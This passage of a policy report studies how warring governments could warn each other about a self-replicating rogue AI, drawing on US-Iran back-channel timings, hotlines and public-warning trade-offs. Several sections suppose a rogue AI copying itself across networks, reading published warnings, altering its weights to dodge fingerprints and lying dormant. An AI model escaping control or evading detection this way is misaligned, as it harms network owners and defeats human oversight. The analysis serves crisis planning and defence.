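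A report can also go to the wrong level of government. SB 53 sends most reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the EU code sends them to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither conducts diplomacy with an enemy state, so someone there would have to recognise the report's importance and pass it to national officials who do. Hugging Face went to law enforcement. In describing its initial response, OpenAI names the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies as outside partners, but no government.

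### Whether to tell the enemy

In the United States, the decision to send a warning would probably go to the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which players acting as that committee had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. In wartime the real committee would also have to decide whether to help an enemy, and its members would have good reasons to hesitate.

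A warning reveals to the enemy that the sender's networks are infected and that operators may soon take parts of them offline, which would give the enemy a good moment to attack. It can also expose intelligence methods. If it lists infected machines in the enemy's country, the enemy learns that the sender can see into its networks and will try to close off that access. An intelligence service would be giving up a source it might need for the rest of the war, in return for cooperation that may never come.

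The worst case is an AI that came from a secret military programme, because the warning would confirm that the programme exists and tell the enemy that working copies of its main product are on the enemy's own computers. Enemy engineers might prefer to study a copy rather than delete it. Some officials may also be tempted to wait because the AI seems to be hurting the other side more.

Governments have kept quiet about accidents even in peacetime. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 almost three days after the explosion, and only after fallout had set off radiation alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden.

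The same reply applies to a self-replicating AI. If copies are already in the enemy's country, its security staff will probably find some of them and may trace them to the sender's addresses, so silence would probably not keep the AI secret. Without a warning, they would have good reason to think the copies were a weapon, and their government might retaliate. Meanwhile, the AI could reinfect machines the sender has cleaned.

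A careful warning can also reveal less than officials fear. Engineers can compute a short fingerprint from the model's files, and recipients can use it to search their own machines for exact copies. The fingerprint doesn't reveal which foreign networks the sender can see. However, the enemy can still use it to find the weights, so it doesn't solve the problem of the secret programme.

If every copy is still at home, however, a warning gives away secrets and gains little. Officials will rarely know for certain, so they have to weigh the odds. Let q be the probability that copies are already abroad, H the harm to their own country that a warning would prevent if they are, and L the cost of disclosure. Warning is then worthwhile when

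qH > L

If officials put L at a tenth of H, for example, they should warn as soon as they think there is more than a 10% chance that a copy has crossed the border. Intelligence services will want to confirm that a copy is abroad first. Confirmation would raise q to 1, but H shrinks during the search because a later warning prevents less. In the slower of the two outbreaks above, seven hours remained after the first discovery, so spending six on confirmation would leave one for everything else.

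## How long messages through neutral states have taken

No government has yet sent a warning about a rogue AI through a neutral state, but the United States and Iran have passed urgent messages through third parties in several crises. Press accounts of January 2020 and of the 2026 war give clock times for some of these messages, so we can separate the time diplomats took to relay them from the time governments took to decide. Most of these figures come from anonymous officials and diplomats, some of whom had an interest in looking quick or in making the other side look slow.

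### The Swiss link in January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American strike killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. The US government then used the Swiss to urge Iran not to escalate. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran. The machine runs on a secure Swiss network that also connects the foreign ministry in Bern and the Swiss embassy in Washington, and only the most senior officials have the key cards needed to use it. Because Switzerland controls the whole network, the United States and Iran never had to agree on a cipher or show each other their own.

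The American message arrived within hours of the strike on Soleimani. According to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, the Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, carried it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, early that morning. The relay took a few hours at most. Zarif responded by calling the US secretary of state a bully, but two days later he telephoned Leitner with a calmer reply to pass on.

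Iran used the link in the other direction on 8 January, after firing missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. Its message said that the attack was retaliation for Soleimani's killing and would end there. According to the New York Times's account, summarised in Baek's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, the Swiss embassy in Tehran sent the message to the Swiss embassy in Washington and to Brian Hook, the State Department's special representative for Iran, within two minutes of receiving it. President Trump had it within five minutes.

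Conditions were close to ideal. The missiles had just landed, so officials in both capitals were already at work. The message was short, and the Swiss had a named addressee who could reach the president. The Corvian diplomat in the invented case had to leave the page with a night-duty officer. Leitner was also well practised. Swissinfo's *Who is Trump's Swiss postman in Tehran?* notes that ambassadors have to be reachable day and night, and that the American mandate had been taking up to half of Leitner's working time.

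The message also required only that Trump not hit back, and in a national address on 8 January he announced economic sanctions instead of military action. The five minutes therefore measure transmission well, but they don't show how quickly an enemy would carry out a request.

A link like this depends on both sides trusting the neutral state's equipment. A month after the crisis, American and German news outlets revealed that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss cipher manufacturer Crypto AG in 1970, which helped them read the messages of more than 100 countries. The Swiss government had received secure versions of the company's machines. But in November 2020, the broadcaster SRF reported that a rival firm, Omnisec, had sold weakened devices even to Swiss federal agencies. Iran kept using the Swiss channel, but a government that suspects someone else is reading its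 messages will take longer to decide what to write.

### The channels of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) told Reuters that its channel was still active and working in both directions (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*). On 11 March the ministry closed its embassy in Tehran and announced that the ambassador and the last five Swiss staff had left Iran by land (FDFA, 2026). It kept the channel open and said it could exercise its mandate from anywhere. The ministry had also evacuated the embassy in June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran (FDFA, 2025, *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran*). After each evacuation, no Swiss diplomat was left in Tehran to carry a fax across the city to the foreign minister.

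Pakistan carried most of the messages that reporters have traced. TRT World's *With WhatsApp and Signal, Pakistan delivered Iran-US ceasefire through deft backroom dealmaking* describes Pakistani officials exchanging calls and texts with the Iranians on WhatsApp and with the Americans on Signal. Their main contacts were Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and US envoy Steve Witkoff. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) also mention a secure relay system whose staff risked a life sentence for leaking.

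A message could cross in moments when the phones worked, but they did not always work. In the Miami Herald's *Trump's Iran deal slowed by couriers in complex peace process* (2026), a diplomat says that WhatsApp messages sometimes took 48 hours to get through because of patchy wartime connections. Delivery alone could therefore take more than twice the upper estimate of S.

Pakistani officials and Qatari mediators also travelled to Tehran, and the trips caused their own delays. In May the Qataris had to obtain guarantees that Israel would not bomb Tehran while they were there. The News' *How the US-Iran deal came together* (2026) recounts that in June American strikes and Iranian counterattacks kept them on the runway in Tehran for almost seven hours.

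### From the foreign minister to the supreme leader

Araghchi could not approve a deal alone, because major decisions belonged to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. A strike on the first day of the war had wounded Khamenei and killed his father and predecessor. Fearing assassination, Khamenei went into hiding and avoided electronic communication. Open's *Wounded and in Hiding, Mojtaba Khamenei Governs Iran by Courier* describes how officials write messages by hand and seal them in envelopes, which a chain of couriers carries to him by car and motorcycle, partly on back roads. His answers return by the same route. Two committees manage the mediation and report to Khamenei, according to i24NEWS's *Mojtaba Khamenei runs the country through handwritten messages in hiding*.

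Whether the couriers' journey counts as relay time or decision time depends on who counts as the responsible official. Araghchi received foreign proposals and had the job of getting them answered, so the relay ended when a proposal reached him, and the couriers' journey was part of the decision. A better link between the neutral state and the foreign ministry would not have shortened that journey, but allowing Araghchi to accept certain terms on his own would have made some of the couriers' trips unnecessary.

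Even a visiting minister could not bypass this system. In early June, Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, flew to Tehran with a letter for Khamenei. Geo News' *Naqvi delivers 'special message' to Khamenei as Pakistan continues US-Iran mediation* (2026) reports that Naqvi gave the letter to Araghchi in a meeting.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate on 2 June that replies took "sometimes upward to five or six days" (Deseret News, 2026), though Al-Monitor (2026) gives his figure as three to five days. American intelligence officials blamed the couriers for major delays, according to News On AIR's *Iran’s supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly living in secrecy at undisclosed location* (2026). Rubio said replies were also slowed because Iran's negotiators had to negotiate within their own system to learn what they were allowed to concede. A senior official told Bloomberg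 that even if the United States gave Iran everything it wanted, signing would take five days.

The best evidence that Pakistan was not the bottleneck is that replies were slow even though Witkoff could also text Araghchi directly and did so more and more.

Two episodes show how long a single document can take. On 6 May the Americans presented a one-page, 14-point memorandum, and Trump expected an answer within 48 hours. The National's *One page, 14 points, no deal* says the answer came through Pakistan four days late. That implies six days in total, although the article's dates fit four or five better. In June the longest wait began when the text was nearly finished. Iranian officials and Qatari mediators settled the main gaps in Tehran on 10 June, but a day later Khamenei had still not approved the result, according to Iran International's *Iran-US talks await Khamenei approval after gaps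 resolved* (2026). Pakistan's prime minister announced the deal shortly before 1 am on 15 June, Tehran time. The four days before the announcement included new American threats, an Israeli strike on Beirut and 17 more hours of talks, so couriers caused only part of the delay.

### Who speaks for the Revolutionary Guard?

By early May, the White House had begun to doubt that Iran's negotiators could deliver a deal. The Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, had gained influence during the war, and American officials suspected that its commanders were overruling the negotiators. Axios' *Inside Trump's secret backchannel to Iran's Revolutionary Guard* describes how the officials tried to find out whether this was true.

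Around 10 May Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, telephoned Nechirvan Barzani, the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region. Barzani had studied in Tehran, speaks Farsi and knows many senior members of the Guard. Gabbard wanted to know whether its commander, General Ahmad Vahidi, supported what Araghchi and the parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had been negotiating. Barzani contacted the Guard and insisted on speaking to Vahidi directly. On 14 May a Guard official arrived at Barzani's office in Erbil with an encrypted phone. Vahidi said on the call that he and the Guard fully supported the negotiators. Barzani immediately rang Gabbard, who briefed the White House.

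Arranging the call took about four days, but the answer came in a single conversation, because the question needed only a yes or no and the man who could give it was on the line. If the phone had already been in Barzani's office, the whole exchange might have taken an hour.

This episode counts as authentication in the time budget. The Americans accepted that Iran's messages came from Araghchi but doubted that his agreement would bind the men who controlled the missiles, and no code or seal can settle that kind of doubt. Recipients of an AI warning would face a similar problem if it came from a foreign ministry and the suspect model belonged to the same country's armed forces.

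This kind of access can also be lost. Pakistani officials had been in direct contact with Vahidi in April, according to one source, but Gabbard told Barzani in May that the mediators could not reach him. Egypt's intelligence chief later established another channel to him. When the Americans next proposed secret talks in Erbil, the Iranians feared that Israeli agents would kill their delegates there or on the way, and the meeting never took place.

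### The ceasefire of 7 April

The exchange with the best-recorded times is the one that stopped the first 40 days of fighting. Trump had given Iran until 8 pm Washington time on Tuesday 7 April to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane for about a fifth of the world's oil, and threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges if it did not. On Monday morning Witkoff called Iran's latest counter-proposal a catastrophe. Pakistani mediators then spent the day passing new drafts between Witkoff and Araghchi.

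The timeline below combines Axios' *How Iran's supreme leader reached a truce with Trump* (2026) with reconstructions by the New York Times (Pager, Rogers and Fassihi, *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran*) and the Wall Street Journal (carried by To Vima).

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday night | The mediators have US approval for a two-week ceasefire, and the decision passes to Khamenei |
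| Tuesday, 8:06 am | Trump posts that "a whole civilization will die tonight" |
| By about 8:35 am | Iranian officials say that they have cut off direct contact with the American negotiators |
| Around noon | The two sides are converging on the ceasefire |
| Shortly after 3 pm | Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publishes the terms and asks both sides to accept |
| Shortly after 5 pm | Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, tells Trump by phone that Iran has agreed |
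| 6:32 pm | Trump announces the ceasefire |
| About 6:47 pm | American forces receive the order to stand down |
| 7:50 pm | Sharif announces that the ceasefire also covers Lebanon |

Accounts of the morning differ. Three Iranian officials told the New York Times that Iran had informed Pakistan it was halting messages to Washington and putting the ceasefire plan on hold. Axios's sources denied that Iran had broken off the talks and saw some momentum. Both versions may be partly right, because the Iranians could stop writing to the Americans and still take calls from Pakistan. Sharif and the Pakistani foreign minister kept calling Iran's president and Araghchi, and officials from Turkey, Egypt and Qatar called too. An intermediary, unlike a direct cable between enemies, lets an angry government refuse to speak to its enemy without losing touch altogether.

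The Iranians agreed under pressure, much of it from outside the relay. According to the Iranian and Pakistani officials whom Pager and colleagues interviewed, China broke the impasse. Its diplomats told Iran to accept now because there might not be another chance, and asked it to open the strait for two weeks. *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, also reports a quiet Chinese role. Iran sells oil to China and gets security from it, so Chinese advice carried a weight that advice from a Swiss intermediary would not.

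Allies added more rounds of messages. GDN Online's *Talks were almost dead*, a Reuters report based on Pakistani sources, says an Iranian strike on a Saudi petrochemical plant nearly ended the talks. Iran said it was answering an Israeli attack and could not negotiate while such attacks continued. Pakistan had no contact with Israel, so it asked Washington for an assurance that Israel would hold back, and only then could it persuade Iran to accept. Sharif made his public appeal at 3 pm, after both sides had agreed in principle. One source said Pakistan would not have made the appeal if it had expected a refusal.

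Munir's call came about eight and a half hours after Iran halted messages, and Trump's announcement came about an hour and a half after that. Relaying messages can explain very little of this delay, since Pakistani officials were on the phone to both sides all night. Khamenei's part is harder to time, but if "Monday night" means between 8 pm and midnight, Iran took 15 to 19 hours to reach the agreement in principle that preceded Sharif's appeal. During those hours, runners carried notes to and from him, and Araghchi pressed Revolutionary Guard commanders to accept.

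The American side also took time to decide. Its negotiators had approved the ceasefire on Monday night, but on Tuesday afternoon Trump was still hearing arguments for and against it. People who had spoken to him an hour or two before the announcement expected him to refuse. Once he had decided, the order reached the forces in 15 minutes.

Agreeing so quickly led to a dispute within a day over whether the truce applied in Lebanon. Sharif had said that it did, and Trump and the Israeli prime minister said that it did not. Israel's strikes on Lebanon that Wednesday killed at least 200 people. Two governments that agreed in a hurry to switch off "infected systems" could just as easily discover the next day that they had meant different systems.

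### Relay and decision side by side

| Message | Relay time | Time to an answer or decision |
|---|---|---|
| American appeal to Iran, 3 January 2020 | A few hours at most | Two days |
| Iranian notice to the US, 8 January 2020 | Five minutes | No answer needed |
| Ceasefire proposal, 6–7 April 2026 | Probably minutes, by phone | 15 to 19 hours for Iran |
| One-page memorandum, 6 May 2026 | Unknown; some phone messages took 48 hours | Four to six days in all |
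| Question to General Vahidi, May 2026 | About four days, mostly to arrange the call | One conversation |
| Nearly finished deal, 10 June 2026 | None, as the talks were in Tehran | About four days |

Messages travelled quickly when a working link and a known recipient already existed, and slowly when the phone network failed or someone first had to create the link. The decisions took from most of a day to most of a week, except for Vahidi's, which only required him to state his own position.

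Six cases are too few for an average, and all of them involve the same two countries. Iran in 2026 was also unusual because its leader was wounded, in hiding and unable to use a phone. But war makes such conditions more likely, since any state whose enemy is killing its leaders will move them around and keep them off the network. Even a state with a less fragmented command might have to wake a president and find the right minister.

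### Were they only haggling?

All the long delays in the table except the first came in negotiations over matters such as sanctions, enriched uranium and control of a strait, whereas a warning about a rogue AI has no terms to negotiate. Some of the delay may also have been deliberate. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, told Bloomberg that the Iranians saw Trump's impatience and thought it best "just to play for time", and Gulf officials agreed. The American side caused delay too. Iran's semi-official Fars news agency accused Trump of adding provisions after American negotiators had accepted a draft. The Trump administration did amend the text in late May while waiting for Iran to sign off, and each amendment had to go through the intermediaries again.

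The April ceasefire helps to show how much of the later delay came from couriers and how much from stalling. Khamenei was already communicating by notes that runners carried, yet he took part in the decisions on both days. If the couriers took about as long in May and June, they account for at most one of the five or six days that Rubio complained about, and the rest was argument or tactics. Their route may have become longer as Iran tightened its security, in which case they could account for more of the delay. Urgency seems to have mattered in July as well. After two weeks of renewed American bombing, both governments answered a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar within the week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks*.

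An AI copying itself through both countries would remove most of the reasons to stall, because a government that delayed would be losing its own computers. For a message that only gives a warning, the January 2020 relay is therefore a better model than anything in the 2026 talks.

Much of what slowed the Iranians down would still apply to a follow-up request. They were deeply suspicious because the United States had bombed Iran after two earlier rounds of negotiations. A person briefed on the talks told the Financial Times that they saw the diplomacy as a possible "precursor to attacks". A request from the same enemy to disconnect data centres would look more suspicious than most of the proposals they spent days examining. An AI spreading through computer networks would also give officials a reason to shut down or distrust the phones that made Pakistan's relay quick.

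Prompt delivery does not guarantee cooperation either. On 3 May a senior American official privately told Iran that the US Navy was about to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and warned it not to interfere. Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026) reports that the message arrived before the operation, but Iranian forces still attacked naval and commercial ships. That message was partly a threat. Recipients might respond better to a warning about a shared danger, but they would first have to believe that the danger was shared.

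The April case also makes an emergency warning look easier than it would probably be, because both leaders already knew the issue and the deadline, which Trump had announced publicly. Dawn's *How we got here* (2026) recounts that Pakistan had offered to host talks two weeks earlier, on 24 March, and had published a peace plan with China on 31 March. The officials who stayed up that night had each other's phone numbers and had read earlier drafts. A warning about a self-replicating AI would probably reach people who had never discussed the subject with the enemy and might need a briefing before they could decide anything.

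If officials can reach a leader only by courier, planners can therefore reasonably assume that a decision on a request will take 15 to 19 hours. The absence of haggling would shorten that time and the unfamiliar subject would lengthen it, but nobody has measured by how much. With S at 10 to 22 hours, the decision would use up most of the time in the slower outbreak and all of it in the faster one, even if the message arrived in five minutes.

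## Choosing between a neutral relay, a direct line and a public warning

A government that has to warn its enemy about a rogue AI could go through a neutral state, use a direct line or announce the danger publicly. The choice mainly affects relay time. It also affects authentication, because recipients judge a warning partly by how it reached them. No route shortens the 15 to 19 hours that leaders might need to decide on a request, but if nobody answers on the chosen route, the available time could run out before they start.

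### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded cables home by commercial telegraph. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl. Messages to Washington were slow too. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long private letter for President Kennedy to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff had to translate it, encode it and cable it in parts. By the usual account, the whole text took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington, which is longer than a rogue AI would need to reach a thousand copies at the fast end of the estimates.

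The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened at the end of August. It connected teletypes, machines that print incoming text, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A teletype suits a warning better than a telephone because it prints the message even when nobody at the other end wants to talk.

Ruhl notes that leaders used the line to calm matters during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two superpowers weren't fighting each other in either case, so the line's record doesn't show that it would have worked in a war between them. The 1963 agreement required each government to supply the other with the tapes that encoded its messages, through its embassy in the other's capital. If a war had closed those embassies, the line would have worked only until the tapes ran out.

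### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines, a hotline between the capitals set up in 1998 and a defence telephone link added in 2008. Karson and Koh review how both performed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The following record comes from their review, except for one case from Ruhl.

| Year | Crisis | Use of the line |
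|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Nobody answered calls on the hotline |
| 2001 | Collision of an American and a Chinese military aircraft near Hainan | Nobody answered calls on the hotline |
| 2020 | Chinese fears of a surprise American attack | America's top general reportedly used the defence link to reassure his counterpart |
| 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled other military talks |
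| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the defence link dormant |

The defence link would be too slow for a fast outbreak even if China answered, because officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Isaac Kardon, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023), called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis. He also argued that calls can prevent accidental escalation but not deliberate escalation.

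None of these silences happened in a war. China seems to have used them to show displeasure, and it probably lost little, since the callers mostly wanted to explain themselves or calm things down. A warning about a rogue AI would contain information that the recipient needs, so the recipient would lose more by not answering. But the officials deciding whether to answer would not know that until they heard the message.

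### The AI incident channel of September 2026

Until 2026 neither line had procedures for AI. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. If a safety line were tied to a trade dispute, it could be used as leverage in that dispute.

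Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit that week. Each government then published one sentence about the channel. In the White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used nearly the same wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but with "AI" in place of "SI".

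Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange by November 2026, and the Chinese ministry promised it in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the term is not in the Chinese list. The difference is harmless in a summit statement, but an engineer reading an alert needs to know exactly what each word covers.

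Bessent gave the fullest public description in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the prepared text as saying that either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

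If "its models" means models that a country's own companies built, the phrase doesn't cover a model whose maker is unknown, like the one the engineer in Arland found in the invented case. Officials who read the phrase strictly might spend hours finding out who built the model before they felt entitled to use the line. The September proposal would be easier to apply to such a model because it covered incidents that could affect national security. However, as with California's SB 53, quiet copying might not qualify until it had done some damage.

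A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The published wording also includes no response time, so an alert could reach the right building within a minute and go unanswered until morning. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

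Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits, and describes AI chips and export controls as still in dispute. By early December, neither government seems to have announced a threshold, a staff or an opening date. The two presidents plan to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

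Chinese state media have shown less interest in the channel than Bessent has. The news agency Xinhua's report on his speech (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*) mentions the dialogue but not the alert line. It's a short report on a gala dinner, so the omission may mean nothing.

### Would the channel survive a war?

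Karson and Koh, who wrote before the September agreement, proposed placing such a channel in civilian agencies because they expected military links to be more vulnerable to a break in relations. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Staff would use the line for routine exchanges to keep it working. These are sensible precautions against the kind of political quarrel that silenced the older lines in 2022 and 2023.

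The channel would have more trouble surviving a war, partly because of another of their recommendations. They would limit it to shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, and handle clearly hostile acts by the other state elsewhere. That keeps accusations off the line in peacetime, but wartime officials who find foreign AI agents on their networks will suspect the enemy first. Under this rule, they might stop using the channel just when they most need to ask whether the agents got there by accident.

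The best evidence that a direct line can work during fighting comes from India and Pakistan, whose directors of military operations have long had a hotline. On 10 May 2025, the fourth day of a conflict with missiles and drones, Pakistan had trouble connecting to the hotline, so its diplomatic mission in Delhi passed on the request for a call at 12:37 pm Indian time, according to India's foreign ministry. The two officers spoke by telephone at 3:35 pm and agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. Arranging the call took about three hours, and putting the agreement into effect took less than an hour and a half.

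That is far better than the Chinese record, but the conflict was short and each country still had diplomats in the other's capital. Without the mission in Delhi, Pakistan would have needed another way to ask for the call. Two countries that had broken off relations would need a neutral state to pass on the request. So even countries with a good direct line may need a neutral state to ask the other side to switch its equipment back on, or to deliver new codes.

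Ruhl proposes a direct line between Washington and Beijing without a neutral state, as do Karson and Koh. Karson and Koh prefer two parties because each additional one makes coordination harder and brings its own political agenda, though they would leave room for more later. Their reasoning holds as long as the two governments are talking. In a war, a neutral state's separate relations with each side become useful.

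### CATALINK

CATALINK, a proposed crisis communications system for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, combines features of a direct line and a relay. It would supplement existing hotlines. The Institute for Security and Technology has promoted it for several years. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, who work at the institute, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

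Each member government would have a simple, rugged device for sending short encrypted messages. The messages would pass from node to node through a mesh, a network with no central exchange, so they could take another path if some nodes failed. The nodes would use several kinds of radio and cable link, so the system could keep working if the internet or the power grid failed. The designs would be open to inspection so that members could check the equipment for hidden weaknesses, whereas users of Crypto AG's machines had to trust the manufacturer.

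Some of these features would suit an AI emergency. Operators could disconnect large parts of the internet to contain an outbreak without cutting off their own leaders. Low capacity would hardly matter for a first warning, since the fingerprint of a model's files can be as short as 64 characters. A neutral state with its own device could join the conversation at once if the two enemies got stuck.

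CATALINK is still a proposal, and rivals would have to install the equipment before a war. It would connect leaders, but the head of a cyber agency needs the fingerprint most, so the recipient's government would still have to pass the warning down. A mesh also can't make anyone reply, though the text would still arrive, as with the 1963 teletype.

### Announcing it publicly

A public warning needs no channel. On 28 October 1962, when the private route was too slow, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his letter agreeing to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy answered the same day, before the official text had reached him.

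A broadcast the day before had gone less well. Radio Moscow had read out a letter with stiffer terms than Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October, including the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to work out which letter to answer. By making the new demand public, Khrushchev had also made it harder to drop quietly. For the same reason, a public warning about an AI should leave out any request to the enemy. Leaders who might agree in private to disconnect a data centre would find it much harder to do so if the enemy had publicly told them to.

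A public warning reaches far more people than a private message. A message through Switzerland or Pakistan reaches two governments, but the AI may also be running in forty other countries, and every hosting company there can start looking for it as soon as a public warning appears. Anyone who finds a matching file has confirmed part of the warning without trusting the sender. Announcing a weakness to the whole world also harms the sender, which makes a lie less likely. Wartime governments do publish false claims, though, and the enemy may dismiss the warning as propaganda until its own staff find a copy.

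However, a public warning can reach the right company without giving it enough information. Hugging Face's disclosure in July reached OpenAI within a day, but Hugging Face could not identify the model, so OpenAI did not yet recognise the work of its own agents.

A warning detailed enough to help defenders would also help the AI. A rogue AI could read what was published about it, much as the experimental worm read new security warnings. If it changed a single number in its weights, new copies would no longer match the published fingerprint. It could also lie dormant on some machines, or switch from copying cautiously to copying fast.

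The growth formula gives a rough estimate of how much time defenders might lose if a public warning made the AI spread faster. At p = 0.33 with 54-minute hops, an outbreak of 100 copies needs about 7.3 hours to reach 1,000. If the announcement caused every copy to attack two targets at a time instead of one, the outbreak would need only 4.1 hours. Going public would then have to save the defenders more than three hours to be worth it on speed alone. If the AI was already spreading as fast as it could, the defenders would not lose this time.

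People would react to a public warning too. Worried owners might switch off healthy machines that hospitals or banks rely on, and criminals might look for the AI's weights so they could use them. A government could limit these effects by telling only professional security teams, who already exchange warnings privately. But such networks also split in wartime. FIRST, the main international association of incident response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine.

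### Which route to use

| | Neutral relay | Direct line | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deliver | Minutes to hours on a practised link, days without one | Minutes if staff are on duty, 48 hours or more if the line needs an appointment | Minutes |
| Chance of an answer in wartime | Fairly good, since officials can take a neutral's call while refusing the enemy's | Uncertain | A public reply is possible but may be hostile |
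| Who learns of the outbreak | Both governments and the neutral | Both governments | Everyone, including the AI |
| Reason to believe it | The neutral confirms who sent it | Shared codes show where it came from | Anyone with an infected machine can check |

A direct line is the best first choice if staff on both sides have tested it recently and still answer it. It is fast and does not reveal a secret programme or a weakened network to a third country. It also lets engineers question each other without a diplomat in between. A neutral relay is better when leaders refuse to talk to the enemy directly, as Iran's did on the morning of 7 April. It is also the only private route left once a direct line has stopped working.

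The sender rarely knows in advance which of the two will work, and waiting to find out wastes time. It should therefore use both at once. If the direct line has a 50% chance of getting through within an hour and the relay an 80% chance (invented figures), the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9

The true figure would be lower because both can fail for the same reason, for example if a ministry has ordered its staff to accept nothing from the enemy. Both messages should carry the same text and reference number, or the recipients may lose time working out how the two versions relate, as Kennedy's advisers did.

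It is usually best to delay a public warning briefly, so that the other government can search its networks before the AI can adapt to the news. But with each hour of delay, the number of copies grows by about 37% at p = 0.33 and by about 93% at p = 0.81, so waiting makes sense only while somebody is searching. The sender should go public if the other government hasn't acknowledged the warning through either private route, or if copies are already running in many countries. It should also go public if the AI is clearly reacting to the search, because there is then little secrecy left to protect.

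The private message can state when the public warning will follow. That gives the recipients a reason to answer quickly, but they may read it as an ultimatum unless both governments have agreed on the practice beforehand.

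## Agreeing procedures in advance

Enemy states can agree on a standing procedure for AI alerts by each signing the same text with a neutral state instead of with each other. Russia and Ukraine did something similar in July 2022, when they made separate agreements with Turkey and the United Nations to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Those agreements took months to negotiate, so governments that start negotiating only when a rogue AI appears will finish too late.

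Four existing alert systems show what governments have been willing to accept. States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created duty rooms in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices about missiles and other weapons. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005 require nearly every state to report dangerous outbreaks. The newest system, a UN directory opened in May 2024, lists officials from more than 100 states whom other states can contact during a cyber incident.

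| System | What a state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger another state | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Launches of long-range ballistic missiles; one major bomber exercise a year | At least 24 hours before a launch, 14 days before the exercise |
| International Health Regulations | Any event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessing it |
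| UN cyber directory | Whatever the state chooses | None |

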